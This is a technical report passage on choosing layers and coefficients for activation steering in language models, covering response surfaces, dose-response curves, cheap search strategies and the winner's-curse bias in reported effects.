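MathWorks rates the face-centred design as poor for estimating the squared coefficients. With three centre runs, the standard error of a squared coefficient is 0.63 times the noise in one run, compared with 0.42 for the circumscribed design, which is more precise because it uses more extreme settings. The inscribed design keeps its star points between −1 and 1, but its standard error is 0.84, so the face-centred design is the better choice when the limits on dose are firm.

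Compared with a full three-level grid, central composite designs save more settings as the number of factors grows. According to Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571*, three factors need 15 settings instead of 27, and four need 25 instead of 81.

A Box–Behnken design is an alternative for three or more factors. It omits the corners, where every factor is at an extreme. With three factors, though, it still tests every combination of extremes for each pair of factors while holding the third at its middle level. That would include the highest dose at the most sensitive layer, so a pilot is still necessary.

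### Outside the tested region

The factorial experiment provides a free check on the surface, because the team ran it on the same questions with vectors from the same 250 pairs:

| Layer | Dose | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 6 | 5 |
| 22 | 0.08 | 8 | 10 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 4 | 16 |

Only the first of these settings lies inside the region that the team used to fit the surface. Two predictions outside that region are close, but the prediction for layer 22 at a dose of 0.20 is 12 points too high. Nothing in the fitted equation distinguishes the inaccurate prediction from the accurate ones.

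Farther away, the equation gives impossible results. At layer 14 and a dose of zero, it predicts a gain of −17, although the gain without steering is zero by definition. At layer 31 and a dose of 0.20, it predicts −36, but the gain can't fall below −30 because the unsteered model admits uncertainty on only 30% of the questions.

The surface also assumes that the gain changes smoothly from layer to layer. The correct prediction at layer 12 supports this between layers 10 and 14. The team should still run layers 15 and 16 before relying on the peak, because Jeong and colleagues found strong effects in a band only three layers wide.

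### What theory says about steering strength

A second-order surface is a convenient approximation, with no theory of steering behind it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of the dose curve for a simplified language model and a difference-in-means vector. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, such as all the lowercase letters.
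- Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability depends on the context only through whether the two share a concept, and it is higher when they do.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The model also converts the steered activation into next-token scores with no later layers in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the first two assumptions are unrealistic, but those assumptions make the effect of α simple enough to calculate.

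For each token, let M be its average log-probability after the positive construction contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering then multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM), and the model rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The following invented vocabulary of three tokens shows the result:

| α | "certainly" (M = 0) | "probably" (M = 1) | "unsure" (M = 2) | "probably" or "unsure" |
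|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The probability of "probably" rises and then falls as α increases. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, but that average also rises with α and eventually exceeds all but the highest values of M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens of the target concept peak at a higher α than other tokens. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep gaining probability, and those with the lowest M, which keep losing it.

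The total probability of the target concept, in the last column, rises throughout. It follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, though the curve need not be symmetrical. On a standard logistic curve, the log-odds of the concept would increase by the same amount for each unit of α, but in the table they increase by 1.25, 1.47 and 1.71.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, for which lower is better. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

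½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the damage, whichever way the model is steered. In the example, V is 0.3275. At α = 0.5, the formula gives 0.041 and the exact increase is 0.047. At α = 2, the formula gives 0.655 and the exact increase is 0.963, so the approximation holds only for weak steering.

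Unlike the simplified model, real transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before computing the final scores. When α is very large, the steering vector dominates the rescaled activation, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and cross-entropy levels off.

The group tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text showed the predicted U-shape near zero and the plateau at large coefficients. They also found the predicted rise and fall in token probabilities, although steering early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

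The evidence for the sigmoid is weaker. For each coefficient, the group sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model classified whether the concept was present. According to the appendix, the prediction held more often than it failed, with the poorest results in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed much of the early rise.

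Under the original prompt, any word related to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a sigmoid is plausible for that measure. The team in the example counts incoherent answers as failures, so its gain should rise while steering adds the behaviour and fall once the text deteriorates. A second-order surface can approximate the top of such a curve well, but it fits the flat parts at either end poorly. It is also a poor choice for a measure that rises to a plateau, because a parabola has to turn back down.

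### Fitting a dose–response curve

A four-parameter logistic curve is better suited to a response that levels off at both ends. Pharmacologists use it to relate the dose of a drug to its effect. For positive doses, a common form is

response = A + (B − A) / (1 + (m/α)ˢ)

A is the response at very low doses, B is the plateau at high doses, and s sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint m is the dose at which the response is halfway between A and B. Pharmacologists call this dose the EC50 (half-maximal effective concentration). A drug with a lower EC50 is more potent, meaning that less of it is needed to produce an effect. Pharmacologists distinguish potency from efficacy, which is how large the effect can become.

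The quality of a fitted curve depends on which doses were measured. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. In an earlier project of his, only one of 25 pairs of dose grids (one grid for chat and one for agents) met this rule. In one of the other pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had a response rate of 0.72 at a dose of 4 and zero at doses of 8, 12, 16 and 32. The whole transition took place between 4 and 8, where there were no measurements, so adding doses above 8 would not have helped locate the midpoint.

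### Comparing midpoints in chat and in agents

Pinto used these curves to test whether a coefficient chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The agent prompt used ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. He steered six models to refuse requests more often or less often. He steered two of them in both directions, giving eight combinations of model and direction, or cells. Each cell had 200 requests, the same in both contexts, and he used at least five random vectors of matching length as controls.

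The two contexts used the same task instruction, but only the chat prompt also included encouragement to comply. The comparison therefore includes the effects of both removing that encouragement and using the agent format.

The table gives the midpoints in each model's own units of α. The last column gives the ratio of the effect in the agent to the effect in chat, as a range across doses.

| Model and aim | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Difference (95% interval) | Agent EC50 ÷ chat EC50 | Ratio of effects |
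|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.24 (−1.30 to 0.82) | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.37 (−13.73 to −10.88) | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.05 | 6.19 | −10.86 (−15.81 to −4.61) | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
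| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.88 | 12.38 | −5.50 (−7.85 to −3.18) | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,319.80 | 1,433.73 | −886.07 (−945.45 to −806.49) | 0.62 | Not scored |
| Starling-7B, fewer refusals | 7.31 | 6.94 | −0.37 (−1.21 to 0.49) | 0.95 | Excluded |
| OLMo-2-7B, more refusals | 16.70 | 37.11 | +20.42 (18.86 to 21.77) | 2.22 | Excluded |

The raw differences aren't comparable between models. Gemma's shift of −886 is large in raw units, but its midpoint in the agent is 62% of its midpoint in chat, almost the same proportion as for Qwen2.5-7B with the same aim.

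In all five scored cells, the ratio of effects was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. A researcher who tested only one dose could therefore have concluded that agents are easier or harder to steer than chat models, depending on the dose. Gemma has no score because Pinto added it after fixing the list of cells for this analysis.

For example, suppose the dose curves for chat and the agent both rise from 0 to 1. The chat curve has a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 4, and the agent curve has a midpoint of 8 and a steepness of 1. At a dose of 5, the effect in the agent is 6.5 times the effect in chat. At a dose of 20, it is 0.76 times the effect in chat. A reader could not tell from either ratio that the midpoint moved from 10 to 8.

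Opposite shifts can also produce similar ratios. Llama at a dose of 9 had a ratio of 1.00, and Qwen2.5-7B, steered toward more refusals at a dose of 53, had a ratio of 1.04. The intervals for the two ratios overlap, although the midpoint moved up in Llama and down in Qwen. Pinto found this pair by searching 80 combinations, nine of which had overlapping intervals, so the pair is evidence that such coincidences occur, but not that they are common.

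In all five cells, a shift along the dose axis described the change from chat to agent better than a rescaling of the effect did. This held in four of them when Pinto left out the strongest doses. But the curve also changed shape in three of the five, so the difference between midpoints does not fully describe the change in those cells.

Relative dose does not explain the shifts. The activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent context in all five cells that Pinto checked, so the same coefficient gave a higher relative dose there. This should lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. The difference in dose is also too small to explain the larger decreases. A team that reports η still has to measure the curve in the context where it will use the model.

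#### The shift that came from broken text

The largest upward shift in the table, +20.42 for OLMo-2-7B, is an artefact of how Pinto's fits omit incoherent responses. At a dose of 30, only 23% of the agent's responses were coherent, and among those, steering appeared to raise refusals by 99.5 percentage points. At a dose of 43, only two of the 200 responses were coherent, and the effect was about zero. The fitted curve's main transition is this drop in the effect, so its midpoint, 37.11, falls between the two doses.

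The fitting code made the problem worse because it gives more weight to doses with less uncertainty. When it could not calculate the uncertainty from two responses, it substituted the smallest permitted value, which gave the least informative dose the greatest weight. Reading off the dose at which the response first crossed the halfway level gave a shift of −3.56, in the opposite direction from the fitted shift. Pinto treats this cell as having no identifiable shift.

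Pinto excluded this cell and the Starling cell under a rule he had set earlier for a different reason. The rule requires both midpoints to lie below a limit, the dose at which the real vector stops separating the two contexts more than random vectors do. Excluding OLMo weakened his case that shifts occur in both directions, since it left Llama as the only model with an upward shift. The evidence for Llama's shift is also fragile, because its interval included zero when Pinto dropped the doses at or above the limit (shift 1.35, interval −0.03 to 1.59).

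#### Fifty-six analyses and several failed predictions

Pinto analyzed each cell in 56 ways, varying choices such as the response level that defines the shift, the type of curve and the range of doses. In each of the six admitted cells, at least 52 of the 56 analyses gave the same direction for the shift. Its size varied much more, by a factor of up to three between types of curve. The four-parameter logistic fit best in only one of the five cells compared.

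All 56 analyses use the same responses, so agreement between them does not remove sampling error. Agreement shows that a conclusion does not depend on the method, but readers need the interval for the shift to judge whether the conclusion might change with new requests. Qwen2.5-3B also passed the agreement test, yet its interval includes zero.

Pinto also recorded predictions before seeing the results, and several were wrong. He expected the ratio of effects to be impossible to calculate in some cells, but with wider grids he could calculate it in all of them. He also expected a single measured ratio to be compatible with no shift in all three cells where he could test this, but it was compatible in only two.

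The clearest failure was a method for forecasting the midpoint's shift without generating any text. It had ranked the first four models perfectly, and then the first five. For the sixth, Gemma-3-12B, it forecast an upward shift, the largest of the six after normalisation, but the midpoint moved down. The early success was weak evidence, because Pinto had developed the method on the first four models and a perfect ranking of four occurs by chance one time in 24.

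### Response surfaces in ordinary machine learning

Researchers have used response surfaces to tune machine-learning models for years. *Design of experiments and response surface methodology to tune machine learning hyperparameters* (Lujan-Moreno et al., 2018) applied them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. A factorial experiment first eliminated two hyperparameters that had little effect. The largest effect was an interaction between the weight given to each class and the cut-off for assigning a case to a class. A response surface for the remaining hyperparameters then led to a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.64 at the default settings. This shows that the procedure can find good settings, but not that it beats other searches with the same number of runs.

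Shi, Chiu and Xu (2023), in *Evaluating Designs for Hyperparameter Tuning in Deep Neural Networks*, compared designs on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They varied five hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of neurons. They then used the results from each design to predict the network's accuracy at 486 other settings, half from a full three-level grid and half chosen at random.

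Some of their designs were space-filling, meaning they spread the settings throughout the region instead of placing them at corners and midpoints. A Latin hypercube divides each factor's range into as many intervals as there are runs and uses each interval once. A strong orthogonal array also spreads the settings evenly across combinations of two or three factors. The table gives the typical prediction error.

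| Design | Runs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level factorial | 32 | 0.183 |
| Three-level composite | 34 | 0.102 |
| Strong orthogonal array | 32 | 0.097 |
| Five Latin hypercubes | 32 each | 0.116 to 0.151 |

The strong orthogonal array did best, though only slightly better than the composite design overall. The composite design had an advantage because all its settings also appeared in the three-level grid used for testing. On the scattered settings, the composite design's error was 0.112, compared with 0.068 for the array. The comparison covers one dataset and one network, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

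The choice of equation had a more consistent effect. The errors in the table come from a Gaussian process, also called a Kriging model, and a second-order surface predicted worse for every design and test set. Learning rates in the region spanned a factor of 100, and accuracy was high in much of the region but poor elsewhere. A second-order surface is unlikely to describe such a pattern.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings have similar responses, without fixing the overall shape. The version that Shi and colleagues used is

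y(x) = μ + Z(x) + ε

where μ is a constant, Z(x) is a smooth random function of the settings, and ε is measurement noise. The correlation between Z at two settings decreases with the distance between them along each factor. The prediction at an untested setting is a weighted combination of the measured responses, with nearby settings usually counting most. Far from any measurement, it returns to μ and its uncertainty grows, whereas a parabola keeps falling or rising.

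A Gaussian process is the better choice for a map of all 32 layers and the full range of doses, where the gain may have several peaks or flat areas. It still needs well-placed measurements, because a smooth fit can miss a peak three layers wide that lies between two tested layers. For one layer and a response that levels off, a four-parameter logistic curve needs fewer doses and gives a midpoint that researchers can compare between contexts. The second-order surface is adequate for the team in the example as long as the team stays within layers 10 to 18 and doses of 0.12 to 0.28.

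## Searching a large range of settings on a limited budget

The team in the example fitted its response surface with only 11 runs because it already knew roughly which layers and doses to test. With a new behaviour or model, a team first has to find a suitable range of layers and doses, and testing every layer at every dose takes a lot of compute.

### What a full sweep costs

The total number of answers is the number of settings times the number of prompts times the number of answers per prompt. If a model scores the answers, the number of judge calls is that total times the number of scores per answer.

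The free-text experiments in *Sweep Less, Steer More* covered 22 layers and five coefficients, with 32 prompts for choosing between settings. A judge model scored each answer once for the behaviour and once for fluency. With one answer per prompt, a sweep for one behaviour in one model requires:

- 22 × 5 = 110 settings
- 110 × 32 = 3,520 answers
- 3,520 × 2 = 7,040 judge calls

The study covered five behaviours and three models, so each way of building the vector required a total of 52,800 answers and 105,600 judge calls. Larger models have more layers to test. Herbster and colleagues tested all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B with 112 honesty prompts, so ordinary steering alone, with five coefficients, required 44,800 answers.

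Robertson and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B took about four minutes on one GPU to generate 100 answers, and that judging them took another half minute. At that rate, testing 110 settings with 100 questions each would take just over eight hours. The researchers estimate that their whole study used 4,000 GPU-hours, even though they stored every score and reused it when a later search returned to the same setting.

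Using fewer prompts saves money but makes every score noisier. Testing fewer settings also saves money and keeps each score just as precise, but it may miss a good setting. A cheap way to tell which settings to skip reduces that risk.

### Screening layers before steering

To build the steering vectors, the team has already recorded activations for its construction examples. It can use them to check how well each layer separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. The discriminability index d′, which Braun and colleagues introduced to predict which behaviours are easy to steer, measures this separation along the steering vector. Each example's position along the vector is

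t = (h · v) / ‖v‖

and d′ is the distance between the two group means divided by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |mean(t⁺) − mean(t⁻)| / √(½ · (var(t⁺) + var(t⁻)))

The three invented pairs from the start of the report, with v = (3, 4), show the calculation. The first activation, (9, 7), is at position (9 × 3 + 7 × 4)/5 = 11.0.

| Pair | With the behaviour | With its opposite |
|---|---|---|
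| 1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mean | 11.27 | 6.27 |
| Variance | 0.093 | 0.493 |

The means are 5 apart and the typical spread is √(½ × 0.586) = 0.54, so d′ is about 9.2. Multiplying all the activations by ten would not change d′, so it can be compared across layers with different activation lengths. This value is somewhat too high because it was calculated on the same examples that determined the vector's direction. A team with few examples can build the vector from half of them and calculate d′ on the other half.

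*Sweep Less, Steer More* tested whether layers with a high d′ are good places to steer sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction) and a preference for short-term rewards. For each combination of model and behaviour, the researchers compared the best layer from the full sweep with two choices that need fewer runs. These were the layer with the highest d′, which needs five runs, and the best of the three layers with the highest d′, which needs 15. They report the median share of the best layer's gain that each choice recovered across the 15 combinations.

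| Task and tokens used to build the vector | Top layer (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, mean over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Testing three layers is therefore much safer than relying on one, especially for vectors built from the last token of the response. These vectors also steered worst overall, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues found: activations just before an answer are more useful than those at its end.

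Some results were much worse than the medians. In multiple choice, the top three layers recovered 75% or less of the gain in five of the 15 combinations. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, steering at the selected layers raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer reached 0.96. Some of the variation is noise, because the test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.86 without steering, 0.88 at the best layer and 0.82 at the layers that d′ selected. The recovered share is −200%, but the best layer's gain was only one question out of 50.

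The comparison also leaves out simple alternatives, such as testing three evenly spaced layers. Neighbouring layers often perform similarly, so that might recover much of the gain too.

To reduce the amount of judging, the researchers also tried to predict whether steering had succeeded on a question from the position of the finished answer's activation along the steering vector. In multiple choice, this worked almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a d′ of about 5 to 10, but hardly at all for the two with a d′ of about 2. It was unreliable in free text, so answers still need a judge.

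### When good separation is misleading

A classifier can separate two groups of examples well at a layer where steering has little effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a classifier at every layer of Gemma-2-2B for five tasks with one-word answers, such as completing a sequence of months. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer. But on the sequence task, steering at the layer with the most accurate classifier raised the target word's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. Activations in this model have 2,304 components, so a classifier can nearly always separate two groups along some direction.

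The index d′ is stricter because it uses only the direction that the experimenter will add. But it still measures separation, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* tested it only from layer 10 upward, so a high d′ in the first few layers needs to be confirmed with a steered run.

Billa's alternative is the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activation straight to the model's final step and shows which word the model would predict from it. Billa scored each layer by how often the correct word came first. Steering at the highest-scoring layer achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, a geography task, the highest-scoring layer was the final one, where steering had almost no effect. Excluding the final layer fixed this.

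Always steering layer 24, the second to last, would have done nearly as well as the lens, since it achieved 79% to 100% of the best effect across the five tasks. The lens method also requires a single correct word, so it cannot be used for behaviours such as sycophancy.

For one-word targets, the lens may be more useful for deciding whether to search at all. Across 24 contrasts such as hot and cold, the highest lens score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest steering effect in Gemma-2-2B. Much of this correlation came from contrasts where both the score and the effect were near zero. Among the 12 contrasts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B but remained above 0.8 in three other models.

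### Searching layer and coefficient together

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Robertson and colleagues used a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides the settings already tested into a better group and a worse group. It estimates how common each layer and coefficient is in each group, then tries a setting that is much more common in the better group.

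The search had 50 trials over all layers and nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5, and was repeated with three random seeds. Each trial tested one setting, a combination of layer and coefficient, on 100 questions. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and therefore 720 settings, so 50 trials cover at most 7% of them.

The group then restricted the search to 15 layers. It ranked the layers by alignment, the average cosine between the difference vectors, measured at the last token of the prompt. The restriction reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility in a run from 13.7 to 8.2, averaged over 20 concepts and three models. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average.

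A team doesn't know the best achievable utility in advance, so it can't tell when it has reached 95% of it. It gets this saving in time only if it also sets a smaller budget or a rule for stopping early.

The 95% is also easier to reach than it sounds. Coherence makes up half of the utility score, so a fluent answer with no trace of the concept scores about 50. If the best setting scores 90, 95% of that is 85.5, which is 89% of the gain over 50, so the 95% can't be compared with the shares of the gain in *Sweep Less, Steer More*.

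The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points. For references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest in early layers, but the unrestricted search did best at layers 24 and 25, which the restriction excluded. In such cases, alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment averaged over the response often vary differently across layers. If the correlation between the two patterns is below 0.2, the group searches the top 15 layers from each, usually 20 to 25 in total. This reduced the harmed combinations from eight to four, but the group tested it on the same 60 combinations where it had found the problem.

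Earlier searches on the same model can also narrow the range. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts, so a team that had already steered several concepts could have started its search with those layers.

Robertson's group also reports that the adaptive search needed about 15 trials on average to beat a grid search over every fifth layer and three coefficients. But the grid's highest coefficient was 3, and for eight of the 20 concepts the best setting the group found used a higher coefficient, so some of the adaptive search's advantage came from its wider range of coefficients.

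### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Generating less text per setting also saves computation. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts and collected 1.4 million answers. A judge labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered (no longer addressing the prompt coherently). They then trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing the steered and unsteered models' activations on the same text during the first six tokens.

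For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen in training. Macro-F1 is the average, over the three labels, of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The group used the classifier's predictions to rank 45 strengths for each prompt, generated full answers for up to 20 of them, and stopped at the first success. This method had about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search and generated about 11% as many tokens.

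The 11% doesn't include the resources needed to produce the training data. The search doesn't choose the layer, and it solves an easier problem than choosing one setting for a whole study, because it can use a different strength for each prompt and counts a prompt as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The classifier caught 87% to 93% of oversteered answers, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for understeered. A few tokens may therefore be enough to reject doses that are too strong, but rejecting doses that look too weak would discard good settings. Using the classifier only to reject strong doses fits the procedure that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend, which is to find the strength at which the output breaks down and then search only below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable quality.

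### What a search leaves unmeasured

An adaptive search finds a good setting cheaply because it spends few trials on poor ones. For the same reason, it estimates the effects of the factors badly. Take the four settings from the factorial experiment that used 250 construction pairs, and suppose the team has 12 trials to spend on or very near them:

| Layer | Dose | Gain | Trials in a balanced design | Trials in a search |
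|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.08 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.08 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 26 | 3 | 8 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the balanced design, the average gain is 15 at the high dose and 7 at the low dose, a difference of 8. In the search, the averages are 23.6 and 7.3, so the difference appears to be 16.2. Most of the search's high-dose trials were at layer 12, where a high dose works well.

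Including the interaction in the model corrects for the imbalance but doesn't make up for the missing data. If the trials have equal and independent noise, the standard error for the effect of dose at layer 22 is 0.82 times the noise in one trial with the design, and 1.22 times with the search. The search ran nine of its 12 trials at layer 12, but the standard error there is still 1.06 times the noise in one trial, because only one of the nine used the low dose.

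In exchange for this precision, the design uses nine of its 12 trials on settings that gain 8 points or less, while the search uses four. With hundreds of possible settings, most of them poor, a design over the whole range would waste far more trials. But the team can run a whole design at once on several machines, while an adaptive search needs results from earlier trials to choose its next settings.

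A search may also reveal little about robustness. Herbster and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector could restore honesty or compassion about as well as their two adaptive methods, but performance fell sharply when the layer or coefficient changed slightly. For compassion in Llama, they selected a coefficient of 2. At 4 or more, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. If only the best trial of a search is reported, readers can't tell whether the peak is this narrow or as broad as the one in the team's response surface. That trial's score is probably too high as well.

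### Screen, map, refine

A team can combine the two approaches. It can find a promising region using information that takes little compute to collect, measure that region with a planned design, and improve the setting with a few final runs. Suppose the team in the example now wants to steer a different behaviour in its 32-layer model. Testing every layer at five doses, with 200 questions for each combination, would require 32,000 answers.

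To screen the layers, the team calculates d′ at each one and picks the four with the highest values, plus two from elsewhere in the model in case d′ is misleading. The team then steers at each of the six layers with a moderate and a high dose on 40 selection questions. The high dose also shows where the text breaks down. With 40 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the team should drop only layers that are clearly worse.

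To map the remaining region, the team tests every combination of three layers and three doses, with two extra runs at the centre. Each run uses all 200 selection questions. If good layers turn up in two separate parts of the model, a space-filling design with a Gaussian process is the better choice.

The team refines the result by testing the predicted peak and its closest neighbours, or by letting an adaptive search choose a few settings within the mapped region. The team then adds all these runs to the fitted surface, including those that did badly.

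| Step | Runs | Questions per run | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Map | 11 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Refine | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 27 | | 3,480 |

The total is about 11% of the full sweep. A team that only needs one working setting can skip the map and use those runs for an adaptive search, with more runs if the concept has high granularity. If the team wants to report how layer and dose affect the behaviour, or how precisely others must match its setting, it should use most of its runs for the map.

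## How choosing the best setting inflates the reported effect

In most searches for a steering setting, the team keeps the one with the highest score. A setting is more likely to score highest when chance has raised its score, which is why selection bias is also called the winner's curse.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a team tests K settings. Setting k has a true performance θₖ, which the team would measure if it had unlimited questions. Its score is Xₖ = θₖ + εₖ, where the noise εₖ averages zero. Let w be the setting with the highest score, and let E[·] be the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Then:

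E[X_w] ≥ max θₖ ≥ E[θ_w]

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest score is never below the score of the truly best setting, which has expected value max θₖ. The right-hand one holds because the chosen setting can't be better than the best one. Together they imply that the selection bias, E[X_w] − E[θ_w], can't be negative. Although the noise in each setting's score averages zero, the noise in the winning score doesn't, because positive noise makes a score more likely to win.

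Choosing the highest-scoring setting can make steering appear to work even when it does nothing. Suppose a model gives the target answer to 50% of questions at every setting, and a team scores 110 settings on 50 examples each. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting would therefore score about 68% on average, 18 points above its true rate.

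The table gives the expected excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of settings and examples, assuming that every setting has a true rate of 50% and that the scores are independent.

| Independent settings | 50 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,100 | 23.1 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 3.7 |

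Testing ten times as many settings raises the excess only from 18 to 23 points. Using more examples reliably reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many.

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for choosing the best setting. For a score of 68% on 50 examples, the usual 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which excludes the true value of 50%. That interval would be valid if the team had chosen the setting in advance, but not if they picked it as the best of 110.

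### When the excess is smaller

The 110 scores in a real grid are not independent. A vector added at layer 15 passes through almost the same later layers as one added at layer 16, and coefficients of 2 and 2.5 often lead to the same answer. Neighbouring settings therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a sample of questions that happens to raise one setting's score tends to raise its neighbour's too. Two settings that always give identical answers count as one, because choosing between them cannot inflate the reported effect.

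If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. Noise shared by all the scores raises or lowers them together, so it doesn't affect which setting wins, and it averages zero. With a correlation of 0.63, 110 settings have an expected excess of about 11 points, the same as 10 independent settings, instead of the 18 points expected from 110 independent ones. In practice, the correlation is high between neighbouring settings and lower between distant ones. A team can calculate these correlations if it saves the score for every question.

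The excess also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest. For two settings whose true gains differ by Δ, the expected excess is

s · φ(Δ/s)

where s is the standard error of the difference between their scores and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose the two best settings in the factorial experiment really gain 26 and 20 points, and s is 3.5. The excess is then only 0.3 points, because the better setting nearly always wins. If both really gained 26, it would be 1.4.

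Selection bias is worst where many settings perform about equally, either because steering has no effect or because the response has a broad, flat peak. On a flat peak, picking the wrong setting barely reduces the true effect, but the reported effect is still too high. A fitted response surface reduces this bias because each prediction combines many runs and so is less noisy than a single score.

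### Choices outside the grid

The team may have chosen from more results than there are settings in the grid, for example if it ran some settings more than once. In the response-surface experiment, the three runs of the middle setting produced gains of 27, 28 and 29 points, so reporting only the 29 would overstate the average gain by one point.

Any choice that a team makes after seeing results can have the same effect:

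- **Behaviours.** If a team searches 110 settings for each of ten behaviours and reports only the most successful one, it is choosing from 1,100 scores.
- **Prompt templates and judges.** A team that tries several templates or judge models and keeps the most favourable has added another factor to its search.
- **Metrics and exclusions.** The team may switch from accuracy to the logit difference, or move the fluency limit from 5% to 10%, because the result looks better.
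- **Stopping points.** A team may add questions until the effect becomes significant. With a 5% threshold and five evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

One protection is to report the result under every reasonable alternative, as Pinto did with 56 analyses of each case.

Reporting only favourable cases can mislead readers even when the measurements have no noise. Behaviours differ in how easy they are to steer, and Braun cites earlier findings that some can't be steered at all. If a team tests ten behaviours and reports only the three that worked, a reader who expects similar results for a new behaviour will be disappointed, even if the three numbers are accurate and hold up on new questions.

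The same applies to the choice of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on many more models than the handful used in the original work. One of them, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, without adding a vector. Its original results came only from the first Llama family.

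Da Silva's group tested DoLa on ten models. For each model, they searched four ranges of layers and then six values of a second parameter. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia 6.9B. Of the other eight models, accuracy stayed the same in five and fell by 0.02 to 0.05 in the other three.

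The other two methods are closer to ordinary steering. Function vectors are built from worked examples of a task, and the experimenter adds them to the activations. Task vectors replace the activation at one layer. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families and searched every layer. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. A method may suit the particular model its inventors developed it on, so these results don't show that the original researchers hid failures.

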